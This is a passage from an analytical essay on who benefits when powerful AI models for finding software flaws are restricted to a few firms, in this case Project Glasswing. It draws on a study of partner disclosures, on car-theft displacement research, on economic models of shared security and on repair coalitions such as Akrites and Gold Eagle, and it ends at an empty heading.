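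In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM-5.3 built complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 14%. Restricting a model therefore no longer keeps this skill from attackers. More fixes from Project Glasswing could even increase the risk for users who haven't installed them, at least until they do.

However, attacks have not obviously become faster. The US agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Among flaws added within 90 days of their CVE being published, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24% and 30% were listed by the day their CVE was published, with no trend. Public exploit code appeared slightly later in 2026, at a median of five days, than in 2020 to 2025, when the median was one to two days.

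Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that defenders may have handled many more findings without falling behind. The second is that attackers may not yet be using these models at scale, or not in ways that the catalogues capture. The records can't show which explanation is right, so past patterns are weak evidence of what will happen next year.

Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed is also becoming less reliable. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat a bug they found with a language model as already public, since others can probably find it too. In October three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks of one another, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Anthropic's large stock of unreported findings is more worrying if other people's models can find the same flaws.

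### Clearing malware from other people's routers

Some devices will never receive a fix because their makers have stopped supporting them, and some owners may never learn that a fix exists. Authorities have sometimes responded by accessing the devices directly.

In December 2023 the FBI did this to hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, had infected them with the KV Botnet malware. The group routed its traffic through them so that attacks on American communications, energy, transport and water organisations seemed to come from ordinary local connections. Most of the routers were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates.

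The FBI obtained a court's permission and tested its method on the same router models. It then sent commands to the infected routers that deleted the malware and blocked contact with the machines that controlled it. The Justice Department said the operation did not affect the routers' normal functions or collect the content of anyone's traffic. The FBI told owners afterwards, and where it had no contact details it asked their internet providers to do so.

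This was a strong form of shared defence. One agency acted, hundreds of router owners had nothing to install, and the organisations that the hackers were targeting through the routers also benefited. The operation relied on a court order and knowledge of one piece of malware, and wider access to AI would not have supplied either.

The protection was temporary, because restarting a router removed the FBI's block and left the weakness that had let the hackers in. The Justice Department warned owners that a restarted router could be infected again and urged them to replace models that were no longer supported. In November 2024 the security company SecurityScorecard reported that Volt Typhoon was rebuilding its network with hacked Cisco and Netgear routers. The cleaned machines may not have been among them, because the group could also infect routers that the FBI had never touched, including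 many outside the United States.

Getting better at finding flaws would help little with routers like these. If a model finds another weakness in an abandoned router, the maker will probably not repair it, while an attacker can use it on every unit still plugged in. Only the owner can remove the risk, by buying a new router.

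## What happens to those without the defence

An organisation without defensive AI benefits when a holder uses the tool to fix software that the organisation uses. It is worse off if attackers move on to easier victims because the holders have become harder to break into. Project Glasswing offers a way to see which of these happens, because Anthropic gave a powerful tool to some firms and its rules kept it from others.

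In November 2026 Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, published a study of the programme's first six months. He asked whether firms with access disclosed more flaws, what happened to the outside researchers who used to search those firms' code, and whether attackers used the extra flaws.

### Comparing firms with and without the model

The study follows 13 partner firms: the programme's 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. It compares them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, none of which could join at any point because Anthropic has refused since September 2025 to serve companies that Chinese owners control. It also compares them with 26 large non-Chinese firms that were outside the programme at its launch, such as Oracle, Intel and several banks. That comparison stops in May because some of these firms may have joined in June.

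The method, known as difference-in-differences, compares the change at the partners with the change elsewhere over the same months. Suppose partners went from 30 disclosures a month to 60 while other firms went from 10 to 12. The partners doubled and the others grew by a fifth, so the method credits access with a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or a rise of about 67%. In the study's equation,

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

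N is the number of flaws that became public in a firm's products in a month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always having more flaws than a maker of cheap routers. The month effect accounts for anything that affects every firm at once. β is then the effect of access, provided that flaw counts in the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate.

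Partners' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms (β = 0.784). For a typical partner, which disclosed 29 flaws per month before the launch, that means about 36 more per month. Relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms, the rise was only about 40%, and the evidence was statistically weaker. The non-Chinese firms could use strong public models from US developers, which the Chinese firms could not. This comparison also covers only the first two months after the launch, when the partners' lead over the Chinese firms was smaller too.

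Not all of the 120% rise is due to Mythos Preview. Chinese firms had lost access to every Anthropic model, including Claude Opus 4.6, which anybody else could use from February 2026. When Mosk allowed for a separate effect from February, the estimate of the rise linked to Mythos Preview fell to about 63%, and the February effect was nearly as large. So a good public model may have had almost as large an effect as the restricted one, at least for firms with the staff to use it.

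The Chinese firms are also an awkward comparison because Chinese law makes vendors report flaws to a ministry within two days and limits what researchers may publish. Tighter rules in April would have reduced Chinese disclosures and made the partners look better than they were. But disclosures in Chinese products rose from 157 a month in the six months before the launch to 193 in the six months after it, and a test that set the launch date a year earlier found no effect. Even so, public data cannot show flaws that the Chinese authorities kept out of every database.

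The usual formulas can also overstate certainty when there are only 13 firms. Mosk therefore estimated the effect for each firm separately and tested whether the average of the 13 could be zero. The test rejected a zero average (p = 0.002). Dropping any one firm left β between 0.69 and 0.87, so no single firm produced the result.

Partners disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws as would be expected from the comparison, although "high-impact" here only means above the median for damage. The median time between reserving a flaw's CVE number and publishing the flaw also fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that partners were reporting new discoveries rather than clearing old reports. This interval doesn't show how soon partners published flaws after finding them, because a vendor may reserve the number only when the fix is ready.

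Most people who benefit from the tool don't have it themselves. Windows, iOS and Chrome run on a large share of the world's computers, and a disclosed flaw usually comes with a fix. Customers of the excluded firms didn't get this benefit. Two of the Chinese firms with the most published flaws, Tenda and TOTOLINK, make routers, and attackers take over routers like theirs in large numbers to build networks of infected devices.

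### Did repairs keep up?

Finding more flaws would help less if vendors then took longer to fix them. The study therefore compared how long partners and other companies took to fix flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to them. The partners did not become slower relative to the others, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu, which package software for their users, handle the next step. According to Mosk, their security teams had no access to Mythos Preview but still shipped fixes for flaws affecting the partners' products in a median of one day, as before. The benefit therefore reached users without the tool through security teams who also lacked it.

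This evidence covers only publicly disclosed flaws. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, most not yet disclosed, while the study implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. There may therefore be a shortage of repair capacity that the data don't show. The study also doesn't measure whether users installed the fixes.

### Researchers who moved to other code

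Many people who search for flaws work independently, and vendors pay them bug bounties for valid reports. These researchers did not get Mythos Preview, and from April 2026 they were competing against the partners' own teams, who had it.

The study follows 7,237 outside researchers and teams credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024, and measures how much of each one's work that year was on the partners' code. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese vendors, and were as likely as before to report something in a given month.

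Firms without the tool can gain from it this way, because some of the human attention it displaced went to their code, but the gain is small. The 981 researchers who had done more than half their work on partners' code had each been finding about 0.02 flaws a month elsewhere. An increase to two and a half times that rate adds roughly 30 flaws a month across all 981, compared with the more than 3,300 a month that non-Chinese vendors outside the programme were disclosing before the launch.

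Some veterans of the partners' code went elsewhere, but newcomers more than replaced them. Outside reports on that code roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had no credits in 2024. The 57% comes from a comparison between established researchers, and part of it may continue a drift that began in 2025.

### A smaller share of flaws exploited, but the same number

Attackers can read everything the partners publish, so doubling the disclosures might have doubled the attackers' opportunities. Mosk checked this against two catalogues of exploited flaws, from CISA and VulnCheck. He counted evidence of attacks only within a fixed period after publication, so that recent flaws would not look safer just because attackers had had less time.

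| Change at partner firms | Against 267 Chinese firms | Against 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6% (could be chance) |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7% (could be chance) | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share under attack by the day of publication | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
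| Number exploited within three months | Too few Chinese cases for a reliable estimate | No significant change |

The shares of flaws exploited within three months fell mostly because the partners disclosed more flaws. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the flaws the partners together disclosed each month within that time. If the number of disclosures rises by two thirds and those 6.5 stay the same, the share drops from 1.9% to about 1.1% without anybody having prevented an attack.

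If holders had prevented attacks by finding flaws that attackers were about to use, the number of zero-days (flaws that attackers already use when they become public) should have fallen. It had not, but it is too early to tell whether holders prevented attacks. Attackers had probably prepared most of that summer's zero-days before the launch, and the partners have only about four a month, so even a large drop would be hard to see within half a year.

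The counts are also imprecise. Attacks within three months fell by an estimated 34%, with a 95% range from a 68% fall to a 38% rise. Mosk concludes that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks on the partners but not a moderate change in either direction. That is right for the two-month and three-month counts, but the range for attacks within one month includes a doubling, since it extends to 2.6 times the earlier level.

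So far, the extra disclosures do not seem to have hurt people who use the partners' products. Evidence about users of the excluded firms' products will arrive late. The median first sign of an attack appears on the day of publication for exploited flaws in the partners' products, but 175 days later for those in Chinese products. Few of the cases involving Chinese products reach CISA's catalogue. The partners' own security teams do part of this detection work, and they see most of what happens to their own products.

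### Why a visible defence can push attacks onto others

Economists have found displacement easier to study in car theft, because one device, the Lojack tracker, produced opposite results in two countries. Lojack is a small radio transmitter that an installer hides in the car. When the owner reports a theft, the company or the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal.

Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, set out why the results can differ. A thief steals a car if

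B(1 − P) − J·P ≥ C

where B is what a chop shop (a garage that breaks up stolen cars) pays for it, P is the chance of getting caught first, J is the cost of going to jail and C is the cost of stealing the car.

In an invented example, a chop shop pays $1,000 for a stolen car, jail is as bad for the thief as losing $4,000, and each theft takes $300 worth of time and tools. The chance of getting caught is 10% without a tracker and 60% with one. Stealing a car without a tracker is worth $900 − $400 = $500 on average, which is more than $300, so the thief does it. Stealing one with a tracker brings an average loss of $2,000 ($400 − $2,400), even before counting time and tools.

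If one car in ten has a tracker and a sticker marks it, the thief steals from the other nine owners instead. If nothing marks it, every car carries an average risk of 15%. A theft is then worth $850 − $600 = $250, which is less than it costs, so the thief leaves all ten cars alone. This protects the nine owners who didn't buy a tracker.

In the United States, anyone could buy a tracker, and it came without a sticker. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply in the centres of cities where the Lojack tracker was available, while other crimes did not change appreciably. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the same research, every three trackers in a central city prevented about one theft a year. Theft rates fell by 50% in Boston after Lojack arrived and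 by 35% in Newark, though other causes may have contributed to declines that large.

A hidden tracker did not make its owner's car less likely to be stolen than the car next to it, but only improved the chance of getting it back. Owners therefore received less than a tenth of the total benefit, and Ayres and Levitt concluded that people buy far too few trackers. In software terms, the hidden private defence worked as a shared one.

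In Mexico, Ford fitted the trackers as standard in certain models in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had them, so thieves could tell which new cars to avoid. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) measured the effects using insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004.

| | Change in theft risk | Thefts a year |
|---|---|---|
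| Protected Ford models in the four states | Down 48% | 119 fewer |
| The same models in states without the service | Up 52% | 22 more |

About 18% of the prevented thefts moved elsewhere, so thieves still stole fewer cars overall. In states within about 320 kilometres of the service, the theft risk for the protected models rose by 156%. The thieves seem to have wanted parts for particular models, so they travelled to find unprotected cars of the same model rather than steal different ones nearby.

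The 18% includes only the displacement that the study could detect. For other models outside the four states, the estimate is 42 extra thefts a year, give or take 49. That could easily be noise, but if real it would be nearly twice the 22. The estimate of displacement also depends on the method. In the 2008 draft, Gonzalez-Navarro calculated that most of the prevented thefts moved to neighbouring states. The published paper covers a slightly different period and uses a different statistical model.

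Visible protection doesn't always push crime into nearby unprotected areas. After the 1994 bombing of a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires, the government put a round-the-clock police guard on every Jewish institution in the city. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) found that car theft fell steeply close to the guards and did not change appreciably outside that narrow area. However, the unprotected blocks may not be a clean comparison. Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013) re-examined the episode in *Do Police Reduce Crime?* and pointed out that the city had moved police from unprotected blocks to protected ones.

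### Do attackers on computers move too?

An attacker can often tell from outside which version of a program a server runs, and so whether it is missing a patch, but usually can't tell whether anybody is watching the network until they are inside. Access to defensive AI can be visible or hidden. Anthropic named its launch partners but not the roughly 150 organisations it added in June, so an attacker choosing between two water companies can't look up which one has Mythos.

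Hidden car trackers deter theft because thieves fear jail, but an intruder working from another country seldom has much to fear. If J is zero in the example, the thief steals every car, because even a tracked one is worth $400 and takes only $300 of effort to steal. Hidden monitoring still takes up an intruder's time and may waste an expensive exploit, but it probably deters much less than Lojack did and so benefits the neighbours less.

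Displacement also happens only when attackers have to choose between targets. A criminal gang that negotiates each ransom by hand can handle only so many victims, so a failed attack on one company frees time to attack another. A program that tries the same exploit on every reachable server attacks the unprotected ones whether or not the others are defended. If AI lets attackers target everyone at once, there may be less displacement, but only because the unprotected organisations would already be under attack.

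There is little direct evidence, and the figures from Mosk test the idea only indirectly. If attackers had turned from the partners to the 26 other large firms, the partners' number of exploited flaws should have fallen relative to the other firms' number. The estimate is consistent with such a fall, but its range includes no change. Even a clear fall could mean either that the partners had prevented attacks or that attackers had moved to other firms.

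A bigger problem is that the catalogues record which products attackers exploited, not whom they attacked. If a hospital uses AI to watch its network and a gang moves on to a clinic running the same version of Windows, the data may not change. A proper test would need counts of attempted intrusions at each organisation, before and after some of them got the tool. Volt Typhoon's return after the FBI's clean-up fits the idea of displacement, but it is one case, and the group may have been reinfecting some of the same machines.

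### Too much private defence, too little shared detection

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) argues that if protection does push attacks onto others, organisations have the wrong reasons to buy it. The paper also presents a mathematical model of one attacker and one defender who both invest in AI.

The model concerns warning signs. A defender has to watch N possible ways in, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts, and its capacity to process warnings gets thinner as it spreads over more of them. Before either side has invested, the ratio of the attacker's return on extra effort to the defender's is

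R₀ = α·N^ρ / (δ₀·s·[1 + γ(N − 1)])

Here α is the strength of the attacker's AI, δ₀ is the strength of the defender's AI, and s is the defender's capacity to process warnings. The exponent ρ measures how much that capacity thins out, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). γ measures how much a warning at one entry point helps at the others, also from 0 to 1.

With 100 entry points and complete thinning, the attacker's advantage is 100 times what it would be against a single entry point if warnings are of no use elsewhere (γ = 0). If γ is 0.1, it is about nine times. If γ is 1, the number of entry points makes no difference. In this model, even weak connections between warnings greatly reduce the attacker's advantage.

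Bono then considers many defenders, a case outside the model. An attacker picks the target with the highest expected payoff, which is the target's value times the chance of breaking in. Suppose a bank is worth 100 to an attacker and the chance of breaking in is 10%, while a clinic is worth 20 and the chance is 40%. The expected payoffs are 10 and 8, so the attacker chooses the bank. If the bank halves the chance of a break-in, the expected payoff from attacking it falls to 5 and the attacker switches to the clinic.

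The bank has avoided an expected loss of 10, but the clinic now expects to lose 8, so society has gained only 2. The bank would still be willing to spend 9 on that protection, which is why Bono thinks organisations invest too much in private defence.

Organisations invest less in spotting attacks together than would be best for all of them. Some campaigns become visible only when somebody combines signals from many organisations, but an organisation that contributes its signals receives only a small part of the benefit.

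Bono argues for this part but does not derive it. The equations have a single defender, and Bono calls the double inefficiency a conjecture that has not been formally proved for many defenders. The case for sharing warnings across organisations is an analogy with one organisation connecting its own warnings.

How much defenders overinvest depends on how many attacks move to other targets. In the bank's case, 80% of the benefit came at the clinic's expense. In Mexico the figure was 18%, so the 119 thefts that protected owners avoided were only about a quarter more than the 97 that society avoided overall. Protection can also help neighbours, because intruders use hacked machines to reach others. Earlier work that Bono cites found that firms spend too little on protection where breaches spread. The overinvestment argument fits large, attractive targets better than small firms, since the 57%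 of British micro businesses without two-factor authentication are unlikely to be overinvesting.

The idea that better defences push attacks onto neighbours fits determined attackers badly. Bono notes that a state-backed group won't give up on a valuable target when the target's defences improve. The group will switch to simpler methods that reveal less, so its attacks won't move to the neighbours.

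### What displacement does to partial access

The illustration with 1,000 organisations left out displacement. Each organisation started with six intrusions a year through shared code and four through its own weaknesses, and the tool halved whichever kind its holder used it against.

Suppose that 500 organisations hold the tool and use it on their own systems. Each prevents two of its four intrusions, or 1,000 in total. If half of the prevented intrusions move to the 500 organisations without the tool, each of those organisations suffers five intrusions through its own weaknesses instead of four. The total still falls, from 4,000 to 3,500, but everyone outside the programme is worse off in this respect than if nobody had the tool.

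With h holders out of N organisations, p intrusions each, a cut of a and a share m that moves, an organisation without the tool suffers

p + m·a·p·h / (N − h)

intrusions through its own weaknesses.

| Holders | Prevented at holders | Moved to others | Intrusions per non-holder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 4.02 | 3,980 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 5 | 3,500 |
| 900 | 1,800 | 900 | 13 | 3,100 |
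| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 | none left | 2,000 |

A small programme does outsiders almost no harm, because it displaces few attacks and those spread over many organisations. The harm grows as access widens and fewer organisations are left to absorb the attacks. The figure of 13 is surely too high, since attackers would run out of worthwhile targets among the last 100 outsiders and some would give up or look abroad. Still, the burden per outsider would rise well before only 100 were left.

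Displacement also changes how much added misuse is worth accepting at each stage of widening access. Without displacement, each new holder prevents two intrusions a year. With it, going from 20 holders to 500 prevents 480 intrusions a year, or one per new holder, and going from 500 to 1,000 prevents 1,500, or three per new holder. A developer that widens access only halfway therefore prevents the fewest intrusions for the misuse it risks.

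Outsiders may still have fewer intrusions overall. If 20 holders have repaired the shared code, an outside organisation that installs the fixes has three intrusions a year through that code instead of six. Another five come through its own weaknesses, for a total of eight, down from ten. An organisation that doesn't install the fixes has 11. Partial access harms only those who lack the tool and also fail to install the fixes, and the British survey suggests that many of them run very small firms.

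These results depend on the invented share of one half. With the Mexican figure of 18%, the 500 outsiders would go from 4 intrusions to 4.36. If attackers couldn't tell who had the tool and so gave up a tenth of their attempts everywhere, intrusions on outsiders would fall to 3.6. A developer has some control over whether attackers can tell, since it can keep its list of holders private, but less over who gets the tool last. The last few hundred are likely to be firms that would never apply for access, so getting the tool to their IT suppliers could prevent more intrusions than admitting another large company.

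## Who supplies shared defences, and who can withhold them

In the illustration with 1,000 organisations, 20 holders repair the shared code for everyone. Real holders pay for that work while most of the benefit goes to others, so they may do too little of it. They may also sell a repair, delay its release or keep it to themselves.

### Who works when everyone benefits

Varian models two parties that rely on the same system. Each gains v if the system works and pays c per unit of effort, so its expected payoff is

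P·v − c·x

where x is its own effort and P is the chance that the system works, given what both of them do. To put numbers on this, suppose that a combined effort of F gives a chance of F / (1 + F). One unit of effort then makes the system work half the time, and three units make it work 75% of the time. A party working alone would stop when (1 + F)² equals v/c, its ratio of benefit to cost.

In a simple example, a company and a volunteer both use a library that the volunteer maintains. A working library is worth 32 to the company and 4 to the volunteer. Each unit of effort costs the company 2, because its engineers don't know the code well, and costs the volunteer 1. The company's ratio of value to cost is 16 and the volunteer's is 4. Acting alone, the company would put in three units of effort and the volunteer would put in one.

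| How efforts combine | Each party decides for itself | Best result for the two together |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Company 3, volunteer 0: works 75% of the time | Company 0, volunteer 5: 83% |
| Best shot | Company 3, volunteer 0: 75% | Company 0, volunteer 5: 83% |
| Weakest link | Both at the same level, anywhere from 0 to 1: 0% to 50% | Both at about 2.5: 71% |

Under total effort and best shot, the party with the higher ratio supplies all the effort. Once the company has put in its three units, the volunteer would gain at most 0.25 from another unit that costs 1. Under weakest link, extra effort is wasted unless the other party matches it. Neither party gains by changing its effort alone, so it is stable even for both to do nothing.

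This partly supports the case for a few holders, because one party with enough at stake will repair shared code without being asked. But the company does less than would be best for the two together, and the volunteer could do the same work at half the cost. If the company paid the volunteer's costs instead of using its own engineers, it would buy about 4.7 units, the library would work 82% of the time, and both would be better off.

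The shortfall grows with the number of users. If 100 firms each valued the library at 4 and had a cost of 1, they would together supply one unit, the same as a single firm would, although the best total for the group would be 19 units.

Varian proposes fining the party that can protect the system at the lowest cost whenever the system fails, by as much as the failure costs everyone else. In open-source software that party is often an unpaid volunteer, who would probably stop maintaining the library. When a system is only as secure as its weakest link, he finds that a court should set a standard of care and make a party pay only if it fell short. That rule is a much better fit for a company that neglects to install patches.

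The order in which parties commit also matters. Suppose two companies can each work on a shared library at a cost of 1 per unit of work, and the library is worth 16 to the first and 9 to the second. If they decide at the same time, the first does three units and has a payoff of 9. If the first announces beforehand that it will do nothing, the second does two units and the first has a payoff of 10.7, but the chance that the library works falls from 75% to 67%. A coalition whose members all commit at once reduces the temptation to opt out early.

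### When parties can protect only themselves

In Varian's model, the only way to be safe is to improve the shared system. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) lets each party choose between protection, which helps everyone, and self-insurance, such as keeping good backups, which reduces only its own loss.

Suppose 10 firms each expect to lose 100 to attacks. Protection costs a firm 20 and removes a tenth of everyone's risk, while backups cost 40 and remove all of the firm's own loss. A firm that pays for protection saves itself only 10, so each firm buys backups instead. If all 10 had paid for protection, each would have been just as safe for 20. With four firms, each one's protection would remove a quarter of everyone's risk, saving the firm itself 25 for the 20 it spent, so the arrangement could hold if all four started out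 protecting. In a large group whose security depends on its weakest member, a small chance that someone will drop out is enough to make the arrangement collapse into self-insurance.

The best-shot result complicates the case for concentrated holding, which relies on one good searcher being enough. If identical parties decide at the same time, their choices never settle. When nobody protects, everybody wants to start, and once one party protects, the others want to stop. One party with far more to lose than the others can stabilise the situation, but if everyone's starting effort is random, this becomes less likely as the group grows. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that best shot gains more from a "guiding hand" than total effort or weakest link does. They also note that payments between parties could stabilise a small group more easily than a large one, which favours a few holders who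 have agreed on their roles.

They also consider an attacker who always hits the least protected party. The cheapest arrangement for society is then to leave one party undefended and pay for its backups. Nobody would propose this for hospitals, but the result suggests that a programme that protects some organisations and shifts attacks onto others should at least help those others recover.

### Why large firms repair code they don't own

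The big contributors in 2026 fit Varian's description of the party with the most to gain. In *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, the founders of Akrites, an industry effort to repair open-source code, described fast AI-driven flaw-finding as "the present condition of every system we are responsible for". An Amazon Web Services executive gave a similar reason in Help Net Security's *Critical open-source projects get a new security framework* (2026), saying the company was committed to securing the projects its customers depend on.

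AI developers also depend on this code, and they have other reasons to help. Each repaired flaw advertises their models, and a good record helps them defend restricting access. These benefits come mostly from finding flaws, which may be why 2026 had too many people finding them and too few writing repairs. By May, according to Infosecurity Magazine, researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same bugs to the Linux kernel's security list. So the predicted free riding has appeared mainly at the repair stage.

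Two American banks, BNY and JPMorganChase, told the software security company Chainguard that frontier models had found too many flaws in open-source packages for the banks to repair. The banks had the models and a strong reason to act but lacked the skills to make repairs at that scale, so in Varian's terms they were the wrong parties to do the work.

### How the work is paid for

Donations are the simplest source of money. Anthropic's credits and cash for Project Glasswing are the largest example described so far. Alpha-Omega, a fund under the Linux Foundation, gave Akrites its seed money, according to The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws*. But most of the new money has gone into coalitions and commercial services.

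| Initiative | Who runs it | Who gets the repairs | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightwell, May 2026 | IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat | Customers, plus some universities and non-profits for free | One service open to all customers; the other limited to founding partners, with more due around October |
| Athena, June | Chainguard | Members first, then everyone | Over 40,000 flaws processed by early July |
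| Akrites, June | Linux Foundation | Everyone, through the original project | Due to start taking reports in September |
| Gold Eagle, July | US Treasury and the cyber agency CISA | Whoever maintains or uses the affected software | Taking reports since July |

Infosecurity Magazine lists two others. FINOS, a financial-industry group within the Linux Foundation, set up the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA) in June, and NVIDIA introduced the Open Secure AI Alliance in July.

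Lightwell is by far the largest, with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. That is $250,000 per engineer, so the money may largely be those engineers' pay for a year or so. It is far more than the donations, and it pays mainly for what IBM's customers need. Its more exclusive service, Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier, repairs the exact old version of a package that a customer runs. Red Hat engineers assess the flaw, write the repair, check with the original project that it is acceptable, and build and sign a copy for the customer.

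Akrites comes closest to funding a shared defence directly. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), Akrites members provide engineers, expertise and money for a joint team that deals with maintainers on everyone's behalf. Repairs go back to the original project on the maintainers' terms. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will maintain it. In *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*, Poireault (2026) wrote in August that the team was not yet accepting reports.

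The coalitions choose code that is critical or that their members use, so a package used by a few thousand small firms may have nobody with enough at stake to repair it. The head of Endor Labs, a founding member of Akrites, claimed in June that developers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of open-source flaws confirmed in recent months. His company sells security products, but Anthropic's figures at the time were not much better.

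### The US government's clearinghouse

A government can act as the guiding hand that Grossklags and colleagues describe. President Trump ordered a clearinghouse for AI-discovered flaws in June 2026, and the White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. It is meant to reduce duplicate scanning, decide which flaws matter most and get repairs to the organisations that need them. CISA says Gold Eagle supplements private work, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Reports that pass the first checks open a case in VINCE, the system the government already uses to coordinate disclosures.

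Gold Eagle can coordinate but can't order a company to fix anything (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine (*US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*) that coordination does not provide the engineers needed to deploy fixes, and that federal agencies were already missing mandatory deadlines for fixing flaws known to be under attack.

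Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) quotes sharper critics. Alex Stamos, Corridor's security chief, saw no need for the government to step in because the private sector was doing a great job, though he isn't neutral, since Corridor belongs to Athena. Katie Moussouris, who has long worked on how researchers disclose flaws, thought a clearinghouse could be valuable if it checked findings and removed duplicates before maintainers saw them. But she warned that the Carnegie Mellon University centre that handles the reports lacked the money for enough analysts. Reports could then wait weeks or months.

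The legal basis for sharing is also uncertain. Companies that fear lawsuits will share less, whoever holds the AI. The Record reports that Gold Eagle relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from liability when they share signs of an attack with the government or one another. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* warned that this protection ran only until 30 September 2026. In October a senator was still blocking a long-term extension, according to ExecutiveGov's *Why Trusted Data-Sharing Is Top of Mind for FedCiv Leaders* (2026).

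### Keeping a repair from outsiders

Once a repair is in a public project, nobody can take it back. A holder that wants to exclude others therefore has to control when the repair comes out or which versions receive it.

Athena openly gives its members repaired software before anyone publishes the flaws. Members pool the flaws they have found with restricted models, and Chainguard patches them privately. Members that run networks also block attacks on those flaws in advance. The repair is a club good until publication, although the coalition then coordinates disclosure to the original project. Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier is harder to join. Customers need their own flaw reports and access to a model such as Mythos, so a firm without such a model can't buy the repair service either.

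Akrites also starts every report at the highest level of secrecy, and it plans to help operators of critical infrastructure install repairs before attackers can target them. It invites organisations that contribute engineers or money to join. This sensibly discourages free riding, but a small water company with nothing to contribute depends on the members choosing to include it anyway.

An embargo can help outsiders too, because attackers can use a published repair before most users have installed it. If nobody else finds the flaw during a 30-day embargo, outsiders lose nothing by waiting, and power companies are safer when the flaw becomes public. If an attacker already knows the flaw, outsiders are exposed for those 30 days and don't know they need to act. The second case is becoming more likely as models improve, so embargoes should get shorter. The private mailing list that warns Linux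 distributors has long limited secrecy to 14 days.

Private repairs may do more damage in the long run by giving some companies less reason to help. In Varian's model the company improves the library because it can't protect itself any other way. A company that can buy a privately repaired copy is more like the firms with backups, which stop contributing to shared protection. But a private copy needs the same repair again whenever the project releases a new version, so it is usually cheaper to have the project adopt the repair. Akrites' rule that fixes return to the original project makes this the default, and Athena's delay weakens it a little.

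The seller of a closed product decides who gets its security fixes. Microsoft ended free support for most Windows 10 users in October 2025, and businesses that want further security updates pay $61 per computer for the first year, with the price doubling in each of the next two. Microsoft writes these patches anyway, and one more copy costs it almost nothing. The charge encourages customers to move to a newer version, but it also leaves some computers exposed to flaws Microsoft has already fixed.

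Barring a country from using an AI model only partly cuts it off from the model's defensive benefits. Chinese-owned companies can't use Anthropic's models, but anyone in China can install the OpenBSD repair that Mythos Preview made possible. The companies mainly lose the chance to search their own products for flaws with those models.

### Governments that keep flaws secret

An intelligence agency that finds a software flaw can report it, which protects everyone, or keep it secret for spying, which leaves its own citizens exposed too. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly kept the Windows flaw behind WannaCry secret for years and told Microsoft only after somebody stole the exploit. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the attack came two months later.

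The United States now has a formal process in which officials from several agencies weigh whether to disclose a flaw. The published rules let agreements with private sellers or foreign partners restrict disclosure, so an agency that buys a flaw may be unable to report it.

Under a Chinese rule in force since September 2021, makers of network products must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. Researchers generally may not publish the details before a repair exists, and may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker. The ministry can use the reports to warn Chinese companies, but it also ends up with a list of unrepaired flaws in products used worldwide. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a first warning sooner, within 24 hours, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

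Log4Shell shows how the Chinese rule can conflict with shared defence. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found the flaw in 2021 and told the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers could repair it. Chinese media reported that the ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months for not promptly telling the ministry as well.

Gold Eagle is voluntary, which is an important difference. But the president ordered the Treasury to set it up in consultation with the NSA, whose work includes breaking into foreign networks. A company that reports an unpatched flaw therefore has good reason to want a written promise that the government will use the report only for defence. Such a promise would not address Moussouris's warning that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers.

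AI could make governments more or less inclined to keep the flaws they find secret. Secrecy is worth less if other people's models will soon find the same flaw, but a stockpile is easier to maintain if a government's own model can replace a lost flaw in a day.

### How much power withholding gives

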